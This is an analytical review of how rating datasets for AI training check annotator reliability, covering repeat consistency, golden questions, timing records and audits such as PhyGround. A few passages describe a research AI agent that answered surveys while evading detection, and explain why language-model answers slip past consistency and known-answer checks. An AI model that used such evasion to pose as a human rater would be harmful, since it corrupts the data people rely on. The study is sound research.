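Few existing datasets contain planned repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for accidental ones, where the same participant had rated replies to nearly identical prompts. They found 683 such pairs, and in 136 of them (20 per cent) the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

That figure is hard to interpret, because only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical replies. In the other 71, the participant was scoring different replies, which may well have deserved different scores. In a robustness check in the same paper, with the same thresholds, 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (55 per cent) were inconsistent. Most pairs in this larger pool are probably different replies to a single prompt, since PRISM shows participants up to four replies to each opening message.

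Ghafouri and colleagues then narrowed the 136 pairs to 44 in which the prompt, the reply and the model were all the same. The gaps ranged from 15 to 90 points and averaged 35. They sorted these cases into four classes:

| Class | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no opinion to report | 25 | Scores of 10, 50 and 100 for a friendly reply to "Hello" |
| Constructed preference: the person forms a view on the spot | 14 | Scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model |
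| Measurement artefact: the person misread the reply or the task | 4 | Scores of 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt |
| Genuine preference that hasn't settled | 1 | Scores of 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing with a political statement |

The idea of a constructed preference comes from psychologists who study decisions. People often have no ready-made view, so they build one from whatever they notice at the time. Someone might first notice that the answer about Kanye West is balanced, and later that it is evasive. Each score still reflects something the person cares about, unlike a score that comes from a non-attitude.

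Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that these 44 cases can't show how common non-attitudes are, because they selected the cases for their large gaps. Kirk and colleagues looked at duplicate replies in PRISM regardless of the gap and found a different set of 44 cases, with a median difference of one point. Nearly all of these were identical replies to one message, usually from closely related models, so participants could compare the slider positions directly. Rating the same reply again an hour later would probably produce larger differences.

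Ghafouri and colleagues classified the cases themselves. Their appendix describes how "the coder" judged whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content. They treated generic content, such as greetings, as one sign of a non-attitude, and they classified all 18 cases with generic content as non-attitudes. They count this as evidence that the classes are meaningful, but it partly follows from their criteria. They accept that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

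Some of the 44 may not be separate occasions. After the opening message, PRISM shows participants two replies from the same model side by side, and several of the examples, such as "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice", clearly come from the middle of a conversation. Four of the nine examples in the paper also include a score of exactly 50, which is surprising on a slider without visible numbers. If the slider started in the middle, leaving it untouched would produce that score, and the person may have rated one copy of the reply and ignored the other.

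### Similar requests in PluriHarms

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were, from 0 (for example, a question about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (for example, one about trafficking children). Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues used software that measures similarity in meaning to find seven pairs of similar requests. There were 673 cases in which one person had rated both requests in a pair, and in 240 of these (36 per cent) the two ratings differed by at least 15 points.

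Again, many of those differences may be justified. One of the researchers compared the requests and judged that only three of the seven pairs asked for the same thing. In another pair, one request concerned gaining the trust of children under 12 online and the other concerned teenagers. The three equivalent pairs are a better test:

| Subject of the pair | Average harm ratings | People with a gap over 30 points |
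|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

Across these three pairs, 71 per cent of the gaps were 15 points or less and 17 per cent were over 30. One person gave one of the two reactor requests 100 and the other 0.

Ghafouri and colleagues attribute the large gaps to wording. That is plausible for the reactor requests, because the average fell by 15 points. Perhaps, though, people didn't regard those requests as equivalent, since one involved "ignoring alarms" and the other presented the aim as maximising power output. Wording is a less convincing explanation for the app requests, whose averages were nearly the same. Large gaps in both directions must have cancelled out, as you would expect if individual ratings fluctuate. To distinguish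 the effect of wording from fluctuation, the researchers would need some people to rate the same wording twice.

In the other four pairs, the researcher decided which request was worse. In 31 of 392 cases (8 per cent), the person rated the milder request more than 15 points higher. One person gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a request for a more graphic version. Ghafouri and colleagues classify such reversals as non-attitudes, though they can't rule out that this person misread the scale.

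### Are inconsistent annotators more lenient about harm?

The most striking claim in the study is that inconsistent annotators see less harm. For this analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues didn't use the similar pairs. They had three language models sort the requests into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each person and each theme with at least five requests, they then calculated:

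inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of equally many of the person's ratings picked at random

A ratio near 1 means that a person's ratings vary as much within a theme as they do in general, and a lower ratio means that their ratings are more consistent. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half, and there was a strong correlation of −0.65 between a person's ratio and their average rating.

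However, the ratio doesn't measure whether people give the same answer twice. Li and colleagues wrote versions of their requests at eleven levels of harm, so one theme can contain both mild and serious requests. A careful annotator should therefore give a wide range of ratings within a theme.

The limits of the scale could also produce part of the correlation. Dividing by each person's own variance removes the simplest form of this problem, because someone who rates everything between 90 and 100 has little variance within a theme and equally little overall. The upper limit can still compress ratings in some themes more than in others.

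Suppose two annotators agree exactly about the severity of 20 requests, which are divided into four themes. Three themes each contain requests with severities of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100, and the fourth has 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60. One annotator is strict and adds 30 points to every severity, up to the maximum of 100, and the other is lenient and subtracts 20.

| | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings in each severe theme | 90, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 |
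| Ratings in the mild theme | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 |
| Average rating | 91 | 50 |
| Average inconsistency ratio | 0.35 | 0.48 |

The strict annotator appears more consistent, although both judged the requests the same way. The effect depends on severe themes outnumbering mild ones. With one theme of each kind, the ratios are almost equal, at 0.40 and 0.38. So the scale could account for some of the correlation in PluriHarms, but how much can't be determined from this example. Ghafouri and colleagues could check this by leaving out themes where many ratings reach 100.

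Careless answering could produce the same correlation. An annotator who moves the slider at random has a ratio of about 1 and an average of about 50. If careful annotators average more than 50, the random one will look lenient without having any view about harm.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent annotators "flips majority harm classifications for 18.6% of prompts". They repeatedly drew five annotators and recorded whether most of them rated a request above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 of the 150 requests (11 per cent), compared with drawing from everyone. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The 18.6 per cent appears to be the sum of these, 28 out of 150, but only the first 17 changes came from filtering out inconsistent annotators. Some of those would probably have occurred with any random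 half of the annotators, since different panels of five can easily reach different verdicts on a borderline request.

### Does inattention explain it all?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't explain all these inconsistencies, because inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and answer consistently on clear-cut items. They add that inconsistency varies with wording and type of content, which it shouldn't if people were simply disengaged.

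The first point is stronger, though Ghafouri and colleagues give no figures for it, and someone can pass an attention check and still lose focus a few items later. The second is weaker because attention also varies with content. People probably read greetings less carefully than anything else in PRISM, and greetings and similar exchanges made up 18 of the 44 cases. The researchers themselves attribute some of the measurement artefacts to careless reading.

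Their statistical model of the inconsistency ratio provides better evidence against blaming a few bad annotators. Age, education, politics and other personal traits explained almost none of the variation. The variances they report imply that lasting differences between people account for about 11 per cent of the remaining variation, and differences between themes for about half. An auditor who removed the people with the highest ratios would therefore be using a measure that depends much more on the theme than on the person. The result also fits the simpler explanation that some themes contain a wider range of requests.

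### Asking the question in both directions

An older experiment, reported in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022), used a different kind of swap. Sixty crowd workers compared two versions of the image generator DALL-E. One version received the prompt as written, and the other received its words in a random order, so "ball on a chair" might become "chair on a ball". Workers estimated the percentage chance that the first version was better than the second, then the chance that the second was better than the first.

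The two answers should add up to 100. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky allowed for some imprecision and removed anyone whose answers added up to more than 110 in any of four comparisons. They also removed people who weren't native English speakers or had submitted more than once. After all these exclusions, 29 of the 60 workers remained.

The remaining workers showed a larger preference for the unscrambled prompts, and the two ways of asking now gave matching results. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky concluded that the filter removes people who don't understand probability. But some of the improvement comes from the filter itself, because removing people with high totals tends to lower the average estimate that the scrambled system is better, which makes the preference look larger.

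The rule also sets only an upper limit. Someone who answers 70 to everything fails, with a total of 140, but someone who answers 50 or 30 to everything passes. A worker who picks numbers at random has about a one in eight chance of passing all four comparisons. Adding a lower limit, such as 90, would catch workers who always answer 30. Those who always answer 50 would still pass, and the auditor would need a diversity measure to find them.

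### Drift within a session

Repeat consistency treats a change from 70 to 60 the same as a change from 60 to 70. But if most changes go in the same direction, the annotator's standards are drifting. The average of the second score minus the first measures this drift. If someone's second scores are 8 points lower on average over 20 repeats, and the changes have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error is 15/√20, or about 3.4 points. Chance alone would seldom produce an 8-point drop.

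Such a drop may occur because the annotator is tired, or because they have since seen better replies and raised their standards. If no items were repeated, an auditor can check for one by comparing average ratings early and late in the session, provided the items came in random order.

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a more specific cause of drift. They suggest that long exposure to distressing material changes what annotators reward. A strained annotator might start to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and validation over replies that also suggest practical help. They call an annotator's current mood, attention and emotional control the "rater state", and offer a framework for auditing its effects.

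Their model of the effect is simple. Let p₀ be the normal probability of preferring one reply, f the share of answers that people give in the altered state, and δ the change in probability that this state causes. The probability in the whole dataset is then:

p = p₀ + f × δ

If a fifth of the answers come from strained annotators, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose one of two options, an even split becomes 53 to 47. Collecting more answers under the same conditions doesn't remove the shift. Agreement checks may not reveal it either, because annotators who work under the same conditions may shift in the same direction.

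Shared conditions also reduce the information a dataset provides. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 annotators in teams of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between members of the same team, provide only as much information as about 48 independent annotators. The arithmetic is standard, but nobody has measured that correlation among RLHF annotators, so the 0.1 is illustrative, as are the values of f and δ.

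The framework's evidence is about working conditions. Researchers and journalists have documented repeated exposure to violent material, high workloads and poor support among content moderators and people who label unsafe text. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot replies, and they present no measurements of annotators whose preferences changed in this way.

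The rest is a set of proposals. Auditors would check whether preferences change with time on the task or after a run of distressing prompts, after controlling for changes in topic, model and instructions. Stable preferences under those controls would weaken the hypothesis. The framework also makes five predictions. The one that most directly concerns annotators is that their preference for validating replies grows with exposure. Testing it requires data that only developers and their contractors hold.

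The planned pilot study won't test that prediction. It would measure the emotional style of three versions of the language model Tulu 3 8B on 200 prompts. GPT-4o, another language model, judged the newly generated comparisons used to train Tulu, so the pilot can't show whether strain changed human judgements. A developer could test that more directly by giving two groups of annotators the same few comparisons twice, with a batch of distressing material in between for one group and a neutral batch for the other.

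## Do known-answer questions and timing catch low effort and AI-made answers?

An annotator who misunderstands a task can give the same wrong answer every time, so repeated items won't reveal the mistake. Developers can look for it by mixing in items whose correct answer they already know. Many also record how long each answer took and what the annotator did on the page. These checks work best on people who answer without reading, and much less well on answers from a language model, because the model's answers depend on the text of the item.

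### Two kinds of test question

An instructed attention check tells the annotator what to click, such as "choose option 3". A known-answer question, which many developers call a golden question, looks like any other item. For example, the annotator might compare two replies to "What is the capital of Australia?", one saying Canberra and the other Sydney.

An instructed check tests only whether the annotator noticed the instruction. Someone can notice it and still judge the ordinary items badly, or miss it while reading the replies carefully. A known-answer question takes the same kind of work as the ordinary items, so a wrong answer is better evidence that the person's other answers are poor. It is weaker evidence of low effort, since the annotator may believe, for example, that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

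Developers also need to vary where the correct answers fall. If the better reply is always on the left, an annotator who clicks left every time gets a perfect score.

### How many questions, and how many mistakes to allow

Suppose a developer asks five known-answer questions with two options each and removes anyone who gets one wrong. Someone who guesses passes with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. A careful annotator who is right 95 per cent of the time fails with probability 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. In a pool of 900 careful annotators and 100 guessers, this rule would remove about 97 guessers and 204 careful annotators.

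Allowing one mistake protects careful annotators but lets more guessers through. Asking more questions helps with both problems. The last column of the table is for an annotator who reads half of the items and flips a coin on the rest, and so gets 72.5 per cent right.

| Rule | Guesser passes | Careful annotator fails | Half-reader passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 out of 5 | 3% | 23% | 20% |
| At least 4 out of 5 | 19% | 2% | 58% |
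| At least 15 out of 20 | 2% | 0.03% | 52% |
| At least 18 out of 20 | 0.02% | 8% | 6% |

Twenty known-answer questions separate guessers from careful annotators almost perfectly, but annotators who do only half the reading are much harder to catch. A pass mark of 15 lets through about half of them. A pass mark of 18 stops most of them but also fails 8 per cent of careful annotators.

### When annotators choose their own effort

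These calculations treat each person's accuracy as fixed. In practice, annotators decide how hard to work, and they know something about how the company will pay them. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) analyse this in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, using the principal–agent model from economics, in which a principal (here, the company) pays an agent (the annotator) for work whose quality the principal can't observe directly.

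1. The company announces a base payment, a bonus and a test.
2. The annotator chooses a level of effort, θ, which the company can't see.
3. The company checks n answers, estimates θ from them, and pays the bonus if the estimate is high enough.

The annotator wants to maximise the value of the pay minus the burden of the effort, and the company wants to maximise the value of the data minus the pay. Liu and colleagues assume that each extra bit of effort is more burdensome than the last, and that annotators prefer certain pay to a gamble with the same average.

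The pass mark creates a problem. Suppose an annotator needs 80 per cent of the checked answers right to earn the bonus:

| Answers checked | Chance of the bonus at 90% accuracy | Chance of the bonus at 85% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96% | 83% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 93% |
| 400 | over 99.9% | over 99% |

An annotator who lets their accuracy slip from 90 to 85 per cent reduces their chance of the bonus by 13 percentage points if there are 20 checks, but by less than one point if there are 400. A more precise test makes it safer to work just hard enough to pass, so annotators drift towards the pass mark.

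The company can respond by raising the pass mark towards 90 per cent as it checks more answers. But annotators who work as hard as the company wants are then always close to the mark, and some miss it through bad luck. Since annotators dislike risk, the company has to pay more to make the job worth taking.

Liu and colleagues compare the company's result with an ideal in which it could simply set the annotator's effort. They prove that, with the best pass/fail bonus, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to:

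1 / √(n log n)

The shortfall shrinks slowly with more checks, and going from 25 to 100 still leaves about 42 per cent of it. In an ordinary statistical test, where the annotator's effort doesn't respond to the test, the error rate falls exponentially with the number of checks. If 25 checks gave the wrong verdict 10 per cent of the time, 100 would do so about 0.01 per cent of the time.

The slow rate assumes that annotators are risk-averse and can adjust their effort by any amount. If they didn't mind risk, a single check would be enough in theory, because the company could offer a large bonus for one correct answer without paying them extra for the uncertainty. Liu and colleagues' companion paper, *How Humans Help LLMs*, cites a result by Frick and co-authors that a pass/fail bonus closes the gap exponentially fast if annotators can choose only from a few separate levels of effort. Real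 annotators are probably somewhere in between, because they can read a little less carefully, but whether to stop reading altogether is more of an all-or-nothing choice.

The companion paper also suggests a better contract, in which pay rises linearly with measured quality. The shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of checks, so going from 25 checks to 100 cuts it to a quarter. No other contract improves on that rate. Because there is no pass mark, every drop in quality costs the annotator some money. If each check is half as informative, the company needs twice as many.

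### What makes a good known-answer question

Liu and colleagues conclude from the model that the answers to known-answer questions must be certain, for the same reason that repeats work best on pairs with a clear difference in quality. The questions must also look like the ordinary items and cover the same mix of topics. Otherwise annotators may treat them differently, and their performance on them is a poor guide to the rest of their work. Liu and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and about a hundred such questions.

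To find them cheaply, they use an existing reward model to predict the probability p that people prefer the first reply in each pair, and calculate:

certainty = 2 × |½ − p|

The result is 0 for an even split and 1 for certainty. Liu and colleagues tested this on six datasets, and in most of them the reward model's prediction matched the recorded preference for over 90 per cent of the most certain tenth of pairs. They call all six human preference datasets, although GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one of them, UltraFeedback. Even at 90 per cent, two questions in a set of 20 would have an expected answer that contradicts the recorded one, so their suggestion that experts check the selection is sensible.

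A question can also be too easy, which follows from a version of the model that Liu and colleagues describe themselves. In it, effort multiplies the difference between the scores in the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(θ × (r_A − r_B))

An annotator with θ = 0 guesses, and one with θ = 1 is fully careful. If a fully careful annotator would choose A with probability 0.9999, one working at half effort (θ = 0.5) would still choose it 99 per cent of the time. On a closer pair, where the careful annotator chooses A with probability 0.9, the half-effort annotator does so 75 per cent of the time. So if low effort means hasty judgement, very obvious questions won't detect it. They will detect people who flip a coin without reading, because those people get half the questions wrong.

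### Known-answer questions against instructed checks

Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds of question in an experiment with 90 people on the recruitment platform Prolific. Each person saw nine pairs of replies from a safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, and chose the safer reply in each. Two of the nine pairs were tests. For 45 people, these were known-answer questions, whose answers a reward model predicted with more than 99.99 per cent confidence. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to choose a particular reply. Anyone who passed both tests earned a bonus worth half the base payment.

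The researchers then looked at the other seven pairs, which also had fairly clear answers. The table shows the average share that people got right.

| Type of test | People who passed | People who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-answer questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Known-answer questions separated better annotators from worse ones by a wider margin, as the theory predicts, but the evidence is weak. Each person judged only seven pairs, so one answer accounts for 14 points, and the 4-point difference between the two gaps is less than a third of an answer. Even if half of each group had failed, chance alone would typically shift that difference by about five points. The experiment also used only two test questions per person, far fewer than the researchers recommend, and someone guessing would pass both a quarter of the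 time.

The people who failed the test still got more than 80 per cent of the other answers right. A guesser would get 50 per cent, so most of those who failed must have been reading. Some may have had a different idea of what "safer" means, which would lower their scores on both the test and the other pairs even if they were trying.

One of the instructed checks also conflicted with the task, which was to pick the safer reply. In the version printed in the paper, the added sentence told people to choose a reply that explained how to make an ex feel bad on social media. An annotator who read both replies properly but overlooked that sentence would have failed. In the other check, the added sentence pointed to the safer reply, so overlooking it made no difference.

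*Knowing Your Annotator* (Barthet, Trivedi and colleagues, 2023) used tests very different from the main task. Participants used a mouse wheel to follow the changing brightness of a green screen and then the changing pitch of a tone, before rating how engaged players seemed in 30 gameplay videos. The tests correctly predicted, for 16 of 20 annotators, whether they would be reliable on the videos, meaning that their ratings tended to move in the same direction as those of others in their group.

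That 80 per cent combines results for two groups of ten annotators. The tests classed all ten crowd workers as unreliable, correctly by this standard. Among the ten trained researchers and students, the tests wrongly rejected three and wrongly accepted one, so they were right about six. Poor equipment may also explain some failures, because the researchers and students all used the same machine and headphones while the crowd workers used their own.

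### DREAM's five checker videos

In *DREAM*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 3,500 people in China to rate how realistic face-swap videos looked, from 1 to 5. Each person rated 40 videos. The researchers mixed in five checkers, either real videos that should get a 5 or very poor fakes that should get a 1. Missing any checker by more than one point disqualified the whole session, and the annotator had to retake the introductory lecture and redo the session until they passed.

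In all, 1,547 annotators (44.2 per cent) had to redo their work. The rule allowed no misses on the five checkers, so it would produce a high failure rate even among people who were trying. If every annotator had an 11 per cent chance of missing each checker, 44 per cent would miss at least one. If Peng and colleagues had allowed one miss, only about 10 per cent of such annotators would have failed.

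The one-point tolerance is fairly generous for a single video, but requiring five out of five makes the test strict. It stops careless people, since someone who rates at random passes only about 1 per cent of the time, and someone who gives everything a 4 fails on the first poor fake. But it also stops a careful person who gives one real video a 3. Peng and colleagues point out that heavy compression can make a real video look fake. They attribute the failures to the difficulty of the task and to unfamiliarity, as most of the annotators had never heard of deepfakes.

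Ratings of the same video became more alike after people redid their sessions. Peng and colleagues describe the spread with a standard formula, in which m is a video's average rating:

variance = a × (m − 1) × (5 − m)

The value of *a* fell from 0.25 to 0.18. For a video with an average rating of 3, that lowers the standard deviation from 1.00 to 0.85. People may have paid more attention the second time, or the second lecture may have taught them to use the scale in the same way. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed to give a second lecture and session to some people who had passed.

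### Timing and process records

Response times are a useful check because reading takes time. At 250 words a minute, an annotator needs nearly two and a half minutes to read two 300-word replies, so one who chooses between them after four seconds can't have read both in full. In the experiment with Swiss conscripts, response time detected deliberate carelessness far better than runs or standard deviations.

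A short time doesn't always mean poor work, though. A programmer may see in the first line that a reply uses the wrong programming language, and not need to read the rest. In DREAM, people who spent less time on each video were fooled less often, and Peng and colleagues suggest that they were more confident and perhaps better at the task. However, Peng and colleagues counted people as fooled only if they gave a fake video a 5. An annotator who never gives a 5 is never counted as fooled, however briefly they look, so the result doesn't prove that the faster annotators were more accurate.

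Long times are even harder to interpret. Someone may open an item, leave for 20 minutes, and come back to click without reading. If they spend three seconds on each of 19 other items, their average is 63 seconds per item, which looks respectable, but their median is three seconds. Auditors should therefore use medians and compare times only between items of similar length.

Process records show what happened on the page, such as whether the annotator played a video, scrolled to the end of a reply or switched to another tab. A record that someone rated a video without playing it is strong evidence against the rating, but a record that the video played doesn't show that they watched it. These records can also raise false alarms, since an annotator who uses a screen reader may hear a whole reply without scrolling.

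Keeping detailed records also intrudes on workers' privacy. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in four European countries against Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, over its platform Outlier. Outlier has more than 900,000 freelance workers, according to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, describes allegations that up to 19 trackers monitor people while they work, recording keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research collective in Paris, found that the resulting file could be turned into a video of the whole session.

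Scale AI rejected the allegations. It says that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them (Popular AI, 2026, *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*). As of early November 2026, regulators had not found any wrongdoing.

### Spam in Scale AI's work for Google

The best-known account of low-effort answers in commercial work also involves Scale AI. The magazine Inc. obtained internal documents about "Bulba Experts", a programme in which specialists were supposed to help train Google's AI systems. According to Landymore's summary of the report, *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, contributors flooded the programme between March 2023 and April 2024 with what the documents call spam, including gibberish, false information and reasoning written by GPT.

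Former contractors told Inc. that many of these people still got paid. One, who had managed a work queue, said nobody checked whether contributors had the degrees clients asked for, and that the company once sent the team 800 spammers at the same time. Some remedies were crude. Memos called for rejecting or removing contributors from whole countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela, which punishes careful people for where they live. Supervisors were also advised to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a tool meant to recognise text written by ChatGPT.

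A Scale AI spokesperson told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies, and that the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before customers received anything. Both accounts could be partly true, because the documents concern what contributors submitted and the company's reply concerns what it delivered. An outsider can't tell how much spam reached Google without a count of bad answers before and after the checks.

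In a separate leak, Business Insider found 85 documents about projects for Google, Meta and xAI that anyone with a link could open, and some that anyone could edit, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. The documents included at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google's projects. The leak is mainly evidence of poor security and provides little evidence of how common spam was.

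### How often do annotators use language models?

In the most widely cited estimate of AI use by crowd workers, Veselovsky and colleagues (2023) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts. Using keystroke records and a classifier for machine-written text, they estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of the workers had used a language model. That figure doesn't apply to comparisons and ratings, where a chatbot saves less work than it does in writing tasks because someone in a hurry can just click an answer.

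Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is now. In 2025 Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, published a study whose abstract appears in DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025). Westwood built an AI agent that answered surveys on its own and evaded detection 99.8 per cent of the time. He concluded that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer comes from a human. His experiment doesn't show how many such agents are already answering surveys.

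Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that Westwood and others overstate the threat and confuse distinct risks. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a newer study that found chatbots are not yet infiltrating this data. Natalia Pinzón, an outside researcher, called the study rigorous but thought the wider problem was fraud by people, some of whom use language models.

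Both of these more reassuring papers have authors who work for Prolific, which sells access to survey participants and so has a commercial interest in the findings. Rothschild and colleagues disclose this and say that the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which published Westwood's study, rejected their reply.

Auditors can also mistake people for bots. The psychologist Leib Litman found that many of the suspicious survey answers he investigated came from people in other countries who spoke little English and wanted the money, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. Such an annotator may fail a known-answer question because they can't understand it, whereas a language model would pass.

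### Why AI-made answers look careful

A language model's answers usually don't form a degenerate pattern, because they depend on the replies it is judging. It rates good replies higher than bad ones, so the standard deviation and entropy of its ratings look normal. If it clearly favors one of two replies, it will probably choose the same one when the pair is repeated, so its repeat consistency is also high.

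Agreement checks may even favour AI-made answers. Annotators who use the same model will tend to agree with one another, even when the model is wrong, so Dawid and Skene's procedure would overrate them just as it overrates people who all choose the longer reply.

Known-answer questions have a similar weakness, especially when a reward model helps choose them. Liu and colleagues' method picks the pairs on which an AI system is most certain what people prefer, and another AI system is likely to find those pairs easy too. If a language model passes each question with probability 0.998, it will get five out of five 99 per cent of the time, while the careful annotator with 95 per cent accuracy will do so only 77 per cent of the time. A developer who required five out of five would therefore remove careful people far more often than language models.

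Written answers give auditors more evidence than clicks do. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* compares text from language models with what people wrote in three studies from before ChatGPT. The models' answers were more alike and more positive, particularly when they described social groups in answer to sensitive questions. Each answer might look reasonable alone, so an auditor would have to compare many people's answers to notice the similarity. Auditors can do this when a project asks annotators to explain their choices, as Community Alignment did, but not when it records only clicks.

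## What have audits of real rating datasets found?

Lin, Akbari and colleagues (2026) published one of the more detailed audits in *PhyGround*, a study of how well eight AI video generators obey the laws of physics. They recruited 459 people at North American universities, who took part for optional extra credit. Each person watched about 13 generated videos and scored each one from 1 to 5 on three general criteria, such as whether objects keep their shape, and on two to four physical laws, such as gravity. This gave roughly 80 scores per person, enough to look for patterns in an individual's answers.

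### PhyGround's four warning signs

| Warning sign | Cut-off |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation of all the person's scores | 0 (constant) or below 0.3 (near-constant) |
| Share of videos with the same score on every criterion | 100%, or at least 75% alongside another warning sign |
| Average difference from other people's scores for the same video and criterion | Above 1.8 points |
| Behaviour on the page | Median time below 30 seconds, or no video ever played |

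A standard deviation below 0.3 means that an annotator's scores barely vary. Someone who gives mostly 4s and some 3s stays below it only if fewer than one score in ten is a 3. A careful annotator would rarely score so uniformly here, because the platform randomly assigned videos from eight generators of quite different quality.

Lin and colleagues write that they removed people only if several signs appeared together. But they also list constant or near-constant scoring as a reason in its own right, and report that it caused the most removals. Both statements can be true of someone who gives a 3 to everything, because that person also has the same score on every criterion of every video. This one habit triggers two signs, so the second adds no evidence. They call the four signs "mutually independent", which can't be true of this pair. They don't report how many people each rule removed.

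Identical scores can also reflect uncertainty. They were slightly more common on the videos people disagreed about most, and people spent longest on those videos.

The checks would miss most people who score at random. Their scores have a standard deviation of about 1.4, and they almost never give five criteria the same score. Lin and colleagues treat an average difference of more than 1.8 points from other people's scores as a sign of bias or random scoring. But a random scorer differs by only 1.6 points on average if the other scores are spread evenly over the scale, and by less if they cluster near the middle. Someone who gave everything a 5 would exceed the cut-off, differing by about 2.1 points, because the average score was about 2.9. Page times might expose a random scorer who rushed, but Lin and colleagues used them mainly to support the other signs.

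### What removing 107 people changed

The filter removed 107 of the 459 people (23.3 per cent) and 21 per cent of the annotations. Every video had ratings from at least two people before filtering, but 169 of the 2,000 videos did not afterwards.

Lin and colleagues compared the effect on the generators' scores with the effect of dropping people at random. The figures cover only the three general criteria.

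| People dropped | Average change in a generator's score | Largest change |
|---|---|---|
| 20% at random | 0.0247 | 0.0290 |
| 30% at random | 0.0333 | 0.0375 |
| The 23.3% who were flagged | 0.0585 | 0.1065 |

Removing the flagged annotators changed the generators' average scores about twice as much as a random cut of the same size would, so these annotators differed systematically from the rest. They supplied 21 per cent of the scores, so their average score for a generator must have differed from everyone else's by about 0.28 points (the average change of 0.0585 divided by 0.21), and by about half a point for the generator whose average changed most.

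Annotators who always chose the middle of the scale could produce this result. If the flagged people had given every generator an average of 3, removing them would have changed the scores by 0.064 on average and 0.094 at most, close to the reported figures. The filter would have raised the scores of the better generators and lowered those of the worse ones. Lin and colleagues don't report the direction of the changes, so other explanations are possible. But people who give constant answers do seem to favour 3. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025), which collected ratings of explanations, excluded people who gave every explanation the same score, typically a 3.

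To test whether the ranking of the generators was stable, Lin and colleagues randomly split the remaining 352 people into two halves, 100 times. The two halves' overall rankings had an average correlation of 0.93. The ranking also stayed the same when the researchers used medians instead of averages. These checks suggest that another group selected the same way would produce a similar ranking. But every ranking check used only people who had passed the filter, so the checks don't test whether the ranking would be the same without the filter or with different cut-offs.

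Filtering could have changed the order of the generators with the closest scores. The top two are 0.002 points apart, and gaps of 0.043 and 0.021 separate the bottom three, all smaller than the average change from filtering. This comparison is rough, because the overall scores also include the physical laws, and generators whose scores shift together keep their order. The confidence intervals overlap for four of the seven pairs of neighbouring generators when Lin and colleagues resample annotators, and for five when they resample prompts, although they describe the intervals as mostly not overlapping. The larger gaps, such as the one between second and third place, are more reliable.

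### Three more audits

| Dataset | Reasons for removal | Before and after | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhyGround | Constant scores, identical scores across criteria, combinations of weaker signs | 459 to 352 annotators | 23% |
| Virtual try-on | Failed dummy tasks, over 80% identical answers, over 60% disagreement with the majority | 1,149,144 to 480,412 annotations | 58% |
| XPASS-Vis | High mode proportion, large differences between repeated ratings, fast responses | 145 to 129 annotators | 11% |
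| Community Alignment | Failed attention tests, poor or copied written reasons, suspected AI use | More than 350 people removed; 3,603 took part | 9–10% |

For the virtual try-on dataset in *Reference-Free Image Quality Assessment for Virtual Try-On via Human Feedback*, crowd workers judged whether computer-generated pictures of people in new clothes looked natural, slightly unnatural or unnatural. Each person judged 50 pictures, including five dummy tasks with obvious answers. Workers were removed for failing dummy tasks, disagreeing with the majority more than 60 per cent of the time, or giving too many identical answers. Someone who picks one of the three options at random disagrees with the majority about two thirds of the time, so the 60 per cent limit would catch about 80 per cent of such people. The limit on identical answers catches people who always answer "natural", who may agree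 with the majority often enough to pass the 60 per cent limit. The paper doesn't give the number of people removed by each rule or the number of dummy tasks a person could fail before being removed.

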